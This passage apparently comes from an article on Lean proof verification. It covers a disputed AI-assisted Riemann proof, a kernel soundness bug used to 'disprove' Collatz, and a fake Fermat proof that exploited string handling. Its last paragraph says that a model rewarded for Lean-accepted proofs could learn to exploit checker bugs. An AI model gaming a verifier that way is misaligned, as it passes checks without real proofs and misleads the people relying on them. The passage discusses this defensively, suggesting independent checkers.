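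In November, Nielsen also claimed that the Lean code Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not prove it. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof* reports that the Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean said jointly that they had full confidence in the proof.

### When the kernel accepts an unjustified step

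All of this assumes that the kernel works. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof was invalid. It exploited a bug in the kernel, according to a post-mortem by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, which skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Three days after the disproof was published, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The developers had a fix an hour after the bug was reported.

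*The Lean Language Reference* (2026), the official manual, explains that the kernel failed to check certain unused parameters in nested data types. The bug affected even comparator, a tool for validating untrusted proofs. A separate checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel bug and a different bug in nanoda. Later Lean release notes list further kernel fixes, including some for bugs that could get past comparator unless the user also ran an outside checker.

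A fault outside the kernel can mislead people too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof with Lean's blue checkmarks beside it. The proof exploited a function for cutting up strings of text, not a flaw in the kernel's rules.

Someone writing an honest proof is unlikely to trigger bugs like these. They matter more when a model earns a reward for every proof that Lean accepts, because training could then reinforce an exploit that the model stumbles on. Running several independent checkers makes an exploit less likely to succeed, since one proof would have to get past all of them. It doesn't catch a hypothesis that shouldn't be there, because every checker would correctly accept the proof.
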